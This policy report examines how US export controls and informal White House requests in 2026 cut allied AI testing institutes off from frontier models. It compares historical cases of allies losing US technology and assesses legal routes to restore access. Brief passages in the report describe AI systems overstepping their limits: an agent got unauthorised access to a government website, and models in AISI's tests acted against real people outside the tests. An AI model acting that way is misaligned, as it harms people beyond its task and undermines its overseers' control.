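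ENISA waited 101 days after the Commission confirmed the offer, and the export order was in force for only 18 of them. The rest of the delay came from some mixture of bargaining over terms and Anthropic's continuing talks with Washington about foreign partners. A wait this long matters because the models improve quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) cited AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that pace, that length would grow by more than half in 101 days.

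ENISA got access about five weeks after the AI Office's enforcement powers began, but nothing public suggests that those powers led to the access. The Commission credited its "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. In July it had published an action plan that calls for more structured ways to get secure access to advanced models, according to GMF. In October an EU official admitted to the news agency AFP that the same problem could arise again.

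### What if American and EU orders conflict?

Suppose the AI Office orders access to an American model on sale in the EU, and the US Commerce Department forbids the company to release it to foreign persons. If the American order is as broad as the one in June, the company will have to cut off its European customers too. The AI Office would then have less reason to insist on testing the model, because nobody in Europe could use it, although it might still want to check whether the company had broken the Act earlier.

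A narrower American order would cause a conflict that is harder to resolve. The Commerce Department might allow ordinary use abroad but forbid companies to give foreigners a model's weights or a version without safeguards. If the AI Office has ordered that access, the company has several options.

| Company's choice | Position under US law | Position under EU law | What EU testers get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
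| Obey the AI Office | Risks prosecution | Complies | The access they ordered |
| Refuse, but keep selling in the EU | Complies | Risks a fine and an order to withdraw the model | Possibly documents |
| Offer ordinary use only | Complies | The Commission decides whether this is enough | A limited test |
| Apply for a US licence and ask for more time | Complies while it waits | The Commission may extend the deadline | Depends on Washington |
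| Withdraw the model from the EU | Complies | Can still face a fine for earlier violations | Probably nothing |

The company would probably apply for a licence and offer ordinary use in the meantime. Ordinary use might be enough to answer some questions, such as whether the public version refuses dangerous requests. Under the EU's implementing regulation, the company can ask for an extension before the deadline passes if it gives good reasons, and the Commission must consider whether a delay would harm its investigation. The Commission could also try appointing American experts to run the tests in the United States, although they would have to be careful about which technical details they sent to Brussels.

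If Washington refused the licence, the company would almost certainly obey the American order, because violating it could lead to prison, while the EU's penalty is a fine on the company. The company could argue that it should not be fined because American law left it no choice. But the Act allows fines for intentional refusals, and its articles on access and fines do not appear to excuse a company for following a foreign government's order. No court has ruled on a case like this.

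The EU can stop a company from selling an untested model in Europe, but it probably cannot obtain a model that Washington has told the company to withhold. The threat of losing European sales might push the company to lobby for a licence. Carrying out the threat would deprive European users of the model and start a dispute with an American president who already accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The company might also choose to leave the EU market if sales there were not worth the trouble.

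### The other allied institutes

The institutes in Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and Singapore have a weaker basis for access than either AISI or the AI Office. They belong to the international testing network, but none appears to have a legal right to test an American model before release.

South Korea comes closest to having a legal right to test. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on developers of very powerful models and lets the government demand information and carry out inspections, but the fines are tiny for these companies. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, which sets no penalties. Canada, Australia and Singapore do not seem to have a comparable law, so their institutes depend on agreements and goodwill.

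The June export order covered all five countries, and none of their institutes had Mythos 5.1 at its launch. No institute has publicly reported cancelling an evaluation because of the American restrictions. This may be partly because they had little access to lose, since none had received the original Mythos in the spring.

Being affected by a model does not give a government the right to examine it. In his October speech, reported by The Tribune, Narayan described how an OpenAI agent got unauthorised access to information on an Australian government website. Canada has made its worries about dependence official policy. Its AI strategy, released in the week of the export order, promised new alliances to give Canadians more choice of AI tools, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on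 Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

### Should AISI have legal powers?

Pressure for a British law grew in the autumn. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the chair of Parliament's science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident or whether the government was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in November, when its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers to access models as one of ten gaps in Britain's protection.

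A House of Commons select committee heard that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and block a launch. AISI would stay separate and supply technical evidence.

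The main argument for keeping the voluntary system is that cooperation gives testers earlier and fuller access than compulsion would. AISI's record gives this some support. It tested Mythos before the April launch, and OpenAI has let it test models with their safeguards disabled. RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company may be much more willing to share an unfinished model with researchers who can only advise than with officials who can fine it.

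Ministers have defended the current approach mainly by pointing to its results. When reporters asked Narayan about access in October, he spoke of a long-standing relationship with the United States built on trust, according to The Indian Express. The government has not yet formally replied to the committee's report, but replies normally come within two months, so this one should be due in January.

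But the comparison with the EU does not show that legal powers would lead AISI to lose access. Britain started early, and CEPA credits its success partly to staff hired from leading AI companies, early political support and close intelligence ties with the United States. A law would not remove these advantages. The EU, meanwhile, had no enforcement powers until August and has apparently not yet used them to demand access to a model, so nobody knows how companies would respond.

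Keeping the regulator separate from AISI might preserve some of the companies' trust, but it would not preserve all of it. Companies would know that the regulator could use AISI's findings from a cooperative test as evidence for blocking their products. Parliament could limit when AISI shares its findings, but then the regulator might have to repeat the tests.

A British law requiring Anthropic and OpenAI to share their models with AISI would have done little against the June export order, for the same reason that an EU demand would probably fail against such an order. It would have been more useful against the White House's informal request in September, because the companies could have told American officials that they had no choice. Washington could then have issued a formal order, but it would have had to find a legal basis and take responsibility for blocking an ally.

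The access a law secured would depend largely on how Parliament wrote it. A law that covered only models on sale in Britain would have missed Mythos 5.1, and companies could respond to unwelcome demands by launching later in Britain or not at all. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so the threat of losing it would sway companies less. The committee wants safeguards to apply during development, which would help most with Google DeepMind, because it is based in London. For a model that Anthropic or OpenAI develops entirely in the United States, Britain would still need the company's cooperation and the US government's consent.

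## How have allies lost and regained US technology before?

In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from nuclear weapons research that British scientists had helped carry out, and full cooperation did not resume for 12 years. Allies have since faced US controls on arms, hacking tools and satellite navigation. They usually got better access after Congress or US officials changed the rules, often because the ally had something to offer. For satellite navigation, Europe stopped relying on American assurances and built its own system, then shut Britain out of part of it.

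### Nuclear weapons: 12 years without full cooperation

Roosevelt and Churchill merged their countries' atomic bomb projects in August 1943. In September 1944 they agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war unless both governments decided to end it. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, a State Department official, describes how the collaboration broke down. In November 1945 President Truman and Prime Minister Attlee signed a note calling for "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought this entitled Britain to help with building plutonium reactors, because it had given up its own atomic projects at home during the war. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

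On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act. It banned exchanges with other nations, including Britain, about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on secret atomic data to give a foreign country an advantage could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and anyone who did so to injure the United States could face life in prison or execution.

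The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made an exception for any later treaty or agreement that the Senate or Congress approved. The wartime deals did not qualify because they were secret promises between leaders. American officials could not find their copy of the 1944 agreement when a British officer raised it in June 1945.

Britain used uranium as leverage to regain a little access to American nuclear information. From July 1946 Britain and the United States split new ore equally, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 an informal arrangement gave the United States most of the ore and allowed some exchange of information in nine areas. Arneson admits that American officials remained more restrictive than Britain wanted, and blames the 1946 Act. By then Britain had run its stocks down to what it needed for its own work, so it had less to bargain with.

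Spy cases further damaged cooperation. Police arrested the British physicist Alan Nunn May while Congress was debating the 1946 bill. The arrest of another physicist, Klaus Fuchs, in February 1950 helped end talks about a closer arrangement.

Britain regained access to US nuclear weapons data largely by showing that it could build the weapons itself. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and badly shook American confidence. In mid-1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapons data with allies that had made substantial progress of their own. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July.

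### How firm is the 1958 agreement?

The agreement has lasted 68 years, but it guarantees less than its reputation suggests. Under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), each government shares only what it judges will promote its own security without unreasonable risk, and cooperation must follow each country's laws. The United States can therefore refuse a particular British request without breaking the agreement. Britain must protect what it receives and generally needs American permission to pass it to another country.

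The agreement makes a sudden formal exit difficult. Either government can end the exchange of information on its own, but only at the end of a fixed term and with a year's notice. The first term was ten years, and later terms are five.

A separate article on transfers of material and equipment had an expiry date, which the two governments kept extending, most recently by ten years at a time. In July 2024 they agreed to delete the expiry date. The change took effect on 14 November 2024, and the defence minister Luke Pollard (2025, *USA*) has since told Parliament that the whole agreement is now enduring. However, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) keeps the original paragraph on duration. If no earlier amendment changed the timetable, either government could still end the exchange of information in August 2028 by giving a year's notice.

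Britain also cannot enforce the agreement. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* confirms that the two governments must settle disagreements by talking to each other, without going to a court or arbitrator.

Both governments describe the arrangement as useful to the United States. In the White House's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), President Biden told Congress that helping Britain served American interests, partly because Britain commits its nuclear forces to NATO. A British official told a House of Lords committee that very few people are qualified to work on these problems, so it helps to have a separate group of scientists in each country who can challenge each other, according to the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024). He also accepted that Britain receives more goods and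 materials than it sends.

Removing the expiry date ended the renewals that Parliament had used to examine the agreement. The official first called many of the changes housekeeping, but withdrew the word when peers objected.

The United States has at times reduced its nuclear help to Britain without either country ending their agreement. NonPro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) describes a 1987 memo to the British defence secretary on how easily the United States could withdraw. According to the memo, the exchange of information depended heavily on whether Americans thought Britain's own programme was credible. Between 1963 and 1971, when Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, the United States had reduced its support to basic technology.

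The closest parallel to the White House request of September 2026 is from 1973, shortly after Britain joined the European Economic Community. In the US State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation*, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, complains to President Nixon that British officials briefed other Europeans on talks with Washington without telling the Americans first. He says he is cutting Britain off from special intelligence and presenting this as a general review of such relationships. "I am not doing it from the White House," he adds, because he is having the agency heads do it.

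Historians disagree about how much cooperation the United States suspended. *A strained partnership?*, a book, finds that it suspended both intelligence and nuclear cooperation. *A Most Divisive Year*, a thesis on the same events, concludes that officials in the two countries kept working together while their leaders quarrelled. Both could be partly right if the cut was brief or covered only some kinds of information. Either way, Kissinger thought he could cut off an ally quietly, without changing any law or treaty.

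### Arms exports to Australia and Britain

Most American military equipment and know-how needs an export licence from the State Department under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are separate from the BIS rules on chips. For decades even close allies usually had to wait for a licence. In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to create an exemption for Australia and Britain, the two American partners in the AUKUS defence pact, once the department was satisfied that their own export controls were comparable. Australia tightened its law to qualify.

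The department announced the exemption in August 2024 in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), and it took effect that September. Buyers and sellers in the three countries can now trade many military items without a licence, but several conditions apply:

- Foreign recipients must be on a list of authorised users. British companies enrol through their own government, which works with the State Department on approvals, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024).
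- The exemption covers transfers within the physical territory of the three countries.
- The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List, which the State Department uses to keep particularly sensitive equipment and services under licence.

Mondaq's *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade* describes the exemption as covering most commercial defence trade between the partners, but the list of excluded items can include those an ally most wants. When companies asked for more freedom to share missile technology, the department said only that it was looking at other ways to cooperate. It promised Australia, Britain and Canada faster licensing for items outside the exemption.

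Some early changes made the scheme easier to use. Crowell's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption* notes that the department dropped a requirement for an extra certificate when companies transfer classified or especially significant military equipment. Britain issued a matching licence so its companies could ship goods the other way.

The department published a final rule at the end of December 2025, about 16 months after the exemption began. Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues Final Rule implementing AUKUS exemptions* reports that the rule clarified that British and Australian government departments can use the exemption. The need for this clarification suggests that public bodies should not assume a scheme for companies will also cover them. The department left the excluded list unchanged but said it would review the list every year for five years.

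The final rule also added an exemption for moving equipment to support the three countries' armed forces on site. According to DLA Piper (2026), this exemption excludes the same sensitive technologies and any deal large enough to require notice to Congress.

It is too early to say how much the exemption has helped. The Australian government predicted that more than 70% of the American defence exports to Australia that had been subject to ITAR would be eligible, but there seems to be no good public evidence on how many projects have finished sooner.

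The United States has not yet cut off Australia or Britain from this exemption, but it has restricted a similar one for Canada. In 1999 the State Department sharply reduced Canada's long-standing exemption because it feared that equipment was reaching other countries through Canada. It restored much of the exemption in 2001, after Canada introduced stricter checks on the people and companies that handle controlled goods. Canada's friendship with the United States had not protected its access, but Canada was able to fix the specific problem behind the restrictions.

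### Hacking tools and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, including the United States and Britain, that agree on lists of military and dual-use items to control. It succeeded the Cold War committee that coordinated Western controls on trade with the Soviet bloc. Each member puts the lists into its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions.

In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. They were responding to reports that companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or control intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

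Security researchers objected mainly to the control on knowledge. To show that a flaw in a program is dangerous, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and explains to the software's maker how the code works. A spyware developer needs much the same information. A researcher in London could therefore have needed an export licence to help a company in California fix a flaw in its software.

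In May 2015, BIS proposed rules to implement the controls. The rules would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, though BIS would have treated applications for government users in Britain, Australia and New Zealand favourably. BIS also planned to refuse most applications for products that used previously unknown flaws. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders by email, in chat and in bug-tracking systems.

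BIS received nearly 300 comments on its 2015 proposal and never put it into force. But that autumn HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers were to demonstrate new flaws, because it was worried about Japan's version of the rules. Hackers can cause harm without such contests, so the main effect there was to keep a defender away.

The United States went back to the other members and asked for changes, with security specialists from outside government helping its negotiators. In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technical knowledge would not apply to two activities:

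- Vulnerability disclosure, which means identifying a flaw, reporting it or analysing it with the people responsible for getting it fixed.
- Cyber incident response, which means sharing necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

These carve-outs depend on what someone is doing and why. Unlike the AUKUS exemption, they do not require a researcher to enrol as an authorised user or live in a favoured country. They also do not name particular products, so nobody has to update them when new software comes out.

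The carve-outs left the tools themselves under export controls. For most of those tools, BIS created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which took effect in March 2022 and lets exporters send controlled cybersecurity items to most countries without a licence. The exception has tighter rules for many governments that are not close US allies, and nobody can use it if they know or have reason to know that the recipient will break into systems without the owner's permission.

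A working American exception came more than eight years after the original controls. American researchers could wait because BIS had not enforced the controls in the meantime, but an ally that has already lost access has much less time. The carve-outs also help people report flaws they have found, but do not entitle anyone to the product they want to examine, and AISI's main problem in September 2026 was that it did not have Mythos 5.1.

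### From GPS to Galileo

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and gave civilians around the world a free signal. Until May 2000 it deliberately limited that signal's accuracy to around 100 metres, while American and some allied forces used a precise encrypted one. When President Clinton ended the degradation, civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight. In 2007 the US government decided to build its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signal in this way, which was a stronger assurance than a promise not to use it. The United States can still deny the signal in a particular area, for example by jamming it.

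European governments wanted a system they controlled. EU ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002, nearly two years after Clinton's decision. American defence officials objected, partly because Galileo's signals might overlap with military GPS signals, so jamming one could interfere with the other. The two sides settled the technical dispute in 2004. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, more than 14 years after approval.

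Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of the United States denying access to GPS was enough to make allies and rivals build alternatives, because nobody could fully trust assurances. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) adds that unexplained restrictions on AI could lead to the same costly duplication. Fear of denial probably explains a large part of Europe's motive for building Galileo, but European governments also wanted work for their space companies. Europe could take 14 years to build Galileo because the United States had not cut off GPS, and European civilians could use it throughout.

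Britain then lost access to part of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Galileo's Public Regulated Service is an encrypted service for governments that is harder to jam or fake than the ordinary signal. As an EU member, Britain had helped pay for Galileo, and a British company built the navigation equipment for most of the satellites. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the European Commission said that security rules would keep British companies and officials out of the most sensitive work on the encrypted service.

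Britain might still have negotiated permission to use Galileo's encrypted signal, since EU law allows such agreements with non-members. But in November 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May announced that British forces would not rely on a system whose security Britain could not check itself. British participation ended with the Brexit transition period in December 2020. Anyone in Britain can still use the open signal, but the country does not appear to have regained access to the encrypted one. Britain's past payments did not help much because the rights it wanted came with EU membership.

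Britain joined a European satellite project to reduce its dependence on the United States, but lost full access to it. The British government spent two years exploring a system of its own, which it expected to cost billions of pounds, and dropped the plan in 2020. British forces went on using encrypted American GPS.

### Which arrangements lasted?

| Case | What allies lost or lacked | How long | What improved access | What access still depends on |
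| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Information and materials from the United States | 1946–1958 | British weapons tests, a change in US law and a formal agreement | American judgments about security and British usefulness |
| Canada's arms exemption | Much of its licence-free trade | 1999–2001 | Stricter Canadian controls | State Department rules |
| AUKUS arms exemption | Licence-free trade | Until September 2024 | An act of Congress and comparable controls in Australia and Britain | The excluded list and approval of each user |
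| Hacking tools | Clear permission to share research on flaws | 2013 to 2017 for information, and to 2022 for most tools | Researchers' objections and new international talks | The purpose of the exchange and, for tools, the recipient |
| GPS | An accurate civilian signal | Until May 2000 | An American decision | American restraint in a crisis, though Galileo is now a backup |
| Galileo's secure service | Britain's full participation | Since December 2020 | Nothing so far | A new agreement with the EU |

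Formal rules helped in several of these cases, mostly by making access harder to end quickly or by specifying what officials could approve. They did not stop the United States from reducing its nuclear help to Britain in the 1960s. AISI's current access has no published agreement or notice period, so it is weaker than the 1958 arrangement even if relations between the two governments are good.

The 2017 carve-outs are the closest match to AISI's purpose, because they protect people who look for flaws to get them fixed. The nuclear agreement is closer in another way, since it governs continuing access to something the United States considers very dangerous. Proposals to copy parts of these arrangements for AI would have to address several differences.

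### Why AI testing is a harder case

The US government controlled the American nuclear programme, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the wartime project's bombs, materials and technical information to a public commission. Officials could therefore hand over anything the president and Congress agreed to share with Britain. Private companies own the leading AI models, so a promise from the US government would not by itself give British testers access to Mythos or GPT-6. The AUKUS exemption has the same limit, because it lets American arms companies sell to Britain without a licence but does not require them to sell.

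Woodward and Rogoyski think private ownership makes assurances about AI even less credible, because the companies also have obligations to shareholders and creditors. But private ownership could sometimes help allies. Companies like Google had their own reasons to fight the 2015 hacking rules, and Anthropic disliked being cut off from foreign customers in June. These companies have less reason to fight for AISI, which brings them little or no revenue.

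AI also develops much faster than the technology in any of these arrangements did. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and early November 2026. At that pace it would release four or five during the nuclear agreement's one-year notice period, or between annual reviews of the AUKUS list. A rule that named approved models would soon be out of date. A month's delay mattered little to a submarine programme that ran for decades, but it can use up all the time a tester has before a launch.

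An ally that loses access to a closed model also keeps less than Britain did in 1946. British scientists brought home years of knowledge from the wartime project, and Britain used it to build a bomb by 1952. If AISI lost access, it would keep its test results and practice ranges, but without the weights it could not run the model again. Prompting a model also teaches its staff little about how to build a rival.

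Britain also has different things to offer in return. In 1947 it had uranium that the American programme needed, and a decade later it had a hydrogen bomb. Today it has no leading AI developer outside American ownership, so it cannot show Washington that it will soon have an equivalent to Mythos anyway. But its government testers are among the best in the world and have far more money than their American counterparts. That gives US officials a reason to keep AISI involved, much as American weapons scientists valued having a second group to check their thinking.

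This kind of contribution is easier to replace than uranium, because Congress could give the American centre more money. It also leaves most other allies in a weak position. The 1958 law let in only one country, which had made enough progress of its own, and American officials could use a similar test to admit Britain while keeping out Canada or Japan.

British security failures would probably hurt AISI's case too. An American official who opposed sharing could point to the July 2026 incident, when models in AISI's tests acted against real people outside the tests. The Nunn May and Fuchs cases were far more serious, because both men were spies and nobody has suggested that AISI's staff were. But those cases show how events at one site can affect a decision about a whole country. More encouragingly, Canada regained much of its exemption within about two years by fixing its controls.

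AISI may also have to choose between pleasing Washington and helping other allies. Britain coordinates the international testing network and has offered its expertise to countries that cannot test the most powerful models themselves. In 1973, Kissinger complained that Britain had been talking to the rest of Europe without telling him. If the United States gives AISI sensitive details of unreleased models, it will probably want a say over which findings AISI shares with Brussels or Tokyo, as it already has with nuclear secrets.

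## Which agreements or legal exemptions could protect access?

Allied testers faced two kinds of American restriction in 2026, and most of the proposed remedies deal with only one. In June the Commerce Department restricted access under export law, so an exemption in that law might have helped. In September the White House asked companies to hold models back, which an exemption would not prevent. A written promise from the US government could cover both, but it would have to bind the White House as well as the Commerce Department, and neither the US nor the UK government has announced talks on one.

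| Option | Who must act | What it would bind | How it could end | Would it have helped in June? | Would it have helped in September? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence exception for allied testers | BIS | Export licensing | BIS revokes it, without notice | Only if BIS left it in place | No |
| Trusted-partner scheme | The White House and the Commerce Department | Whatever officials agree to | Officials drop a partner | Yes, for testers already on the list | Only if the list covered unreleased models |
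| Access guarantee | Both governments | All US agencies, if the president signs | Notice, or a quiet breach | Probably | Probably, if it covered informal requests |
| US law | Congress and the president | US agencies | A new law | Yes, if it exempted allied testers | Partly, by forcing requests into the open |
| Published criteria | The administration | Officials, loosely | The administration rewrites them | Perhaps | Perhaps, by setting a time limit |
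| Chips tied to certified regulation | Chip-producing countries | Chip exports | A country loses its certificate | No | No |

### A licence exception for allied testers

BIS already has a standing exception for friendly governments, set out in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, under *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Exporters can send many controlled items without a licence to an agency of a "cooperating government" if the agency uses them for official purposes inside a cooperating country. Every government in BIS's country group A:1 qualifies, including those of Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, France and South Korea, as do Singapore and Taiwan. Civilian agencies qualify as well as armed forces, so AISI should be eligible as part of a British government department.

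EU bodies probably do not qualify, because an intergovernmental body is eligible only if all its members are cooperating governments. The rule lists the European Aviation Safety Agency as an example of one that fails this test. Singapore's testers could perhaps also use the exception to get chips without the licence that BIS has required since November, unless the November rule prevents this.

The exception applies to items "consigned to" an agency, wording that suits equipment or a copy of software. If BIS controlled model weights again, a developer might be able to send them to AISI under this exception. It is much less clear that the exception covers a tester in London who prompts a model in Virginia. Critics of the June order argue that prompting is not an export, in which case AISI would not need an exception. If it is an export, BIS would have to decide whether a model can be "consigned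 to" an agency that never receives a copy.

Some exclusions could also rule out the models AISI most wants to test. The exception does not cover "cybersecurity items", a category based on the 2013 controls on intrusion software. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but if BIS classified it as a tool for creating intrusion software, AISI would have to rely on the separate exception for cybersecurity exports.

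BIS also has a category for new technologies that it has not classified elsewhere. eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* bars use of the exception for cooperating governments for anything in that category. If BIS used the category to control dangerous AI abilities, as Mayer Brown suggested, it would need to write a new exception for allied testers at the same time.

The Commerce Department could override even a well-written exception. BIS can suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice to protect national security or foreign policy interests, and it can stop a transaction at any stage. Section 744.22, the military-intelligence rule behind the June letter to Anthropic, also seems to exempt only exports connected with the US government's own work, so an is-informed letter can override the exception for cooperating governments.

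### Testing as a joint American programme

A different part of the same rule looks more promising because it lets a US agency export items without a licence to carry out an American government programme with a foreign government. CAISI could set up a joint testing programme with AISI and provide access to the model itself. The programme would have to be real, because the exception does not apply when an agency merely passes something along for a private company.

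Alternatively, the developer could export the model in support of a joint programme. According to the eCFR, the developer would need a contract with the US agency to supply the model, and written approval from the agency's head naming the items, recipients and any restrictions. This option excludes anything that BIS controls because of chemical or biological weapons, so it might not cover a model that BIS had restricted for its capabilities in biology.

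Either way, the programme must be "authorized by law" and under the president's control. BIS has decided that NASA's cooperation agreements, known as Space Act Agreements, meet this requirement. It could presumably decide the same about a testing agreement between CAISI and AISI.

The UK and US institutes already have an agreement to build on. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says the April 2024 deal covers joint tests, shared access to models and transfers of expert staff. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* also promises personnel exchanges. But the deal is a memorandum of understanding, which normally states the parties' intentions without binding them. It did not get AISI access to Mythos 5.1, and it is unclear how much of it the two institutes still use.

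CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have let AISI keep testing Fable 5 that month by naming it in the letter, as he later named American organisations. If he opposed AISI's access, he was very unlikely to let CAISI provide it. The joint programme would help most when officials are willing to include an ally and a company's lawyers want a clear legal basis before they agree.

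### Why an exemption would not stop an informal request

A licence exception allows a company to share a model but does not require it to, and White House officials can still ask the company not to.

No export control covered Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic could lawfully have given it to AISI on 1 September 2026 without an exception from BIS. An exception published in August would not have changed Anthropic's choice between making AISI wait and annoying the White House, because the later request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, not BIS.

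The exception might have helped a little by making it harder for an official to hint that sharing a model with AISI would need a licence. But Anthropic would know that BIS could revoke the exception.

The October reversal has the same limit. It lets American developers share models with AISI but does not require them to, so a company that would rather avoid the trouble can still refuse.

### Trusted partners

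The June order quickly led to talk of a list of trusted partners. On 15 June, three days after the letter to Anthropic, G7 leaders met for dinner in Evian-les-Bains, France. Representatives of several countries discussed wider access to American models there, mainly with Lutnick, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. A diplomatic source said the partners could be countries or companies. CEPA describes the idea as Lutnick's proposal.

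Partners would have used the models to strengthen their cyber defences. The reports do not mention safety testing, so AISI might have needed its own place on the list even if Britain had been on it.

The summit ended on 17 June without an announced scheme. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes a joint statement calling for finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress on access within weeks. He argued that wider access was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

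After the summit, allies mostly made their own arrangements. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that after the Commerce Department lifted its controls, Anthropic and the administration continued with plans to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The EU sent a delegation to the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on technology, including frontier models. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September after its own long negotiations, and Britain regained its early access in October after separate talks. There is no public sign that the G7 adopted a common scheme.

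CEPA objects that trusted-partner status would turn access into a privilege that Washington could grant or remove at will, and that allies would compete for that status. Woodward and Rogoyski expect that the US government might also ask partners, in return, to limit technology cooperation with China, buy particular products or make security commitments. They cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted similar terms in its AI partnership with the United States.

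A testing institute has more to lose from such a scheme than an ordinary customer does. Part of AISI's job is to publish findings that American companies may dislike. If British ministers thought that an awkward report could get the country removed from the list, they might press AISI to delay or soften it. There is no evidence that this has happened, but ministers would be more tempted to do it the more the country benefited from being on the list.

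Partners might also get a weaker model than Americans do. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will sort allies by the level of AI capability they can use, with some receiving delayed, limited or more closely monitored versions. AISI would learn little from testing a limited version about what the full version could do if it were stolen.

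Still, AISI's access is already a favour, with no published rules. A list of approved users could improve on that if the US government published the conditions for joining and had to give reasons before removing anyone. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help shape the controls and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The AUKUS arms exemption also relies on a list of approved users, but it is backed by an act of Congress.

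### An access guarantee between governments

Oxford researchers told Parliament in July that Britain could not count on access to the most advanced AI. The June order had intensified a debate about whether to treat access as a matter of national resilience or as an ordinary commercial purchase, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. If access is a matter of resilience, governments usually try to secure it through an agreement with each other.

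Woodward and Rogoyski propose that allies negotiate continued access the way they negotiate supplies of energy and military equipment. They want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access ends. The University of Surrey, where they work, stresses that these promises should come from governments, not commercial contracts. A contract can require Anthropic to warn a customer before withdrawing a product, but Anthropic cannot promise to disobey an export order.

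The United States encourages other countries to buy American chips, cloud services and models as a package. Woodward and Rogoyski think buyers should insist on enforceable guarantees of continued service as part of the deal. Allies could bargain with what they control, such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines or Taiwan's chip factories, but Britain has nothing comparable to withhold.

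Chicago Policy Review makes a similar proposal from the American side. Under it, Washington would set up a framework that tells allies what determines their level of access, when the US government can restrict it, and how they are protected against sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit what they pass on. After the July incident in AISI's own tests, American officials would surely insist on the cybersecurity standards and incident reporting.

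Both proposals are about access in general and neither contains draft terms. A guarantee for a testing institute would need clauses something like these:

| Clause | Possible terms | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Named institutes; all new frontier models; use over the internet before and after release, including versions without safeguards; a separate process for weights; both formal orders and informal requests | A list of named models would soon be out of date, and a promise about export orders alone would have missed the September request |
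| Notice | Written reasons five working days before a restriction, or the same day in an emergency; a fixed end date for any American head start | AISI received no reason for losing Mythos 5.1 |
| Grounds for suspension | A theft or serious leak at the institute, a breach of agreed security rules, or specific evidence that the testing itself is dangerous | The June letter cited military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, not allied testers |
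| Review | A meeting of senior officials within two days; access resumes after 14 days unless the president renews the suspension in writing | Access would have resumed on 26 June, four days before the Commerce Department lifted its controls |
| Duration | Five years, with a year's notice to leave and a right to finish tests already under way | The guarantee should outlast a change of government |

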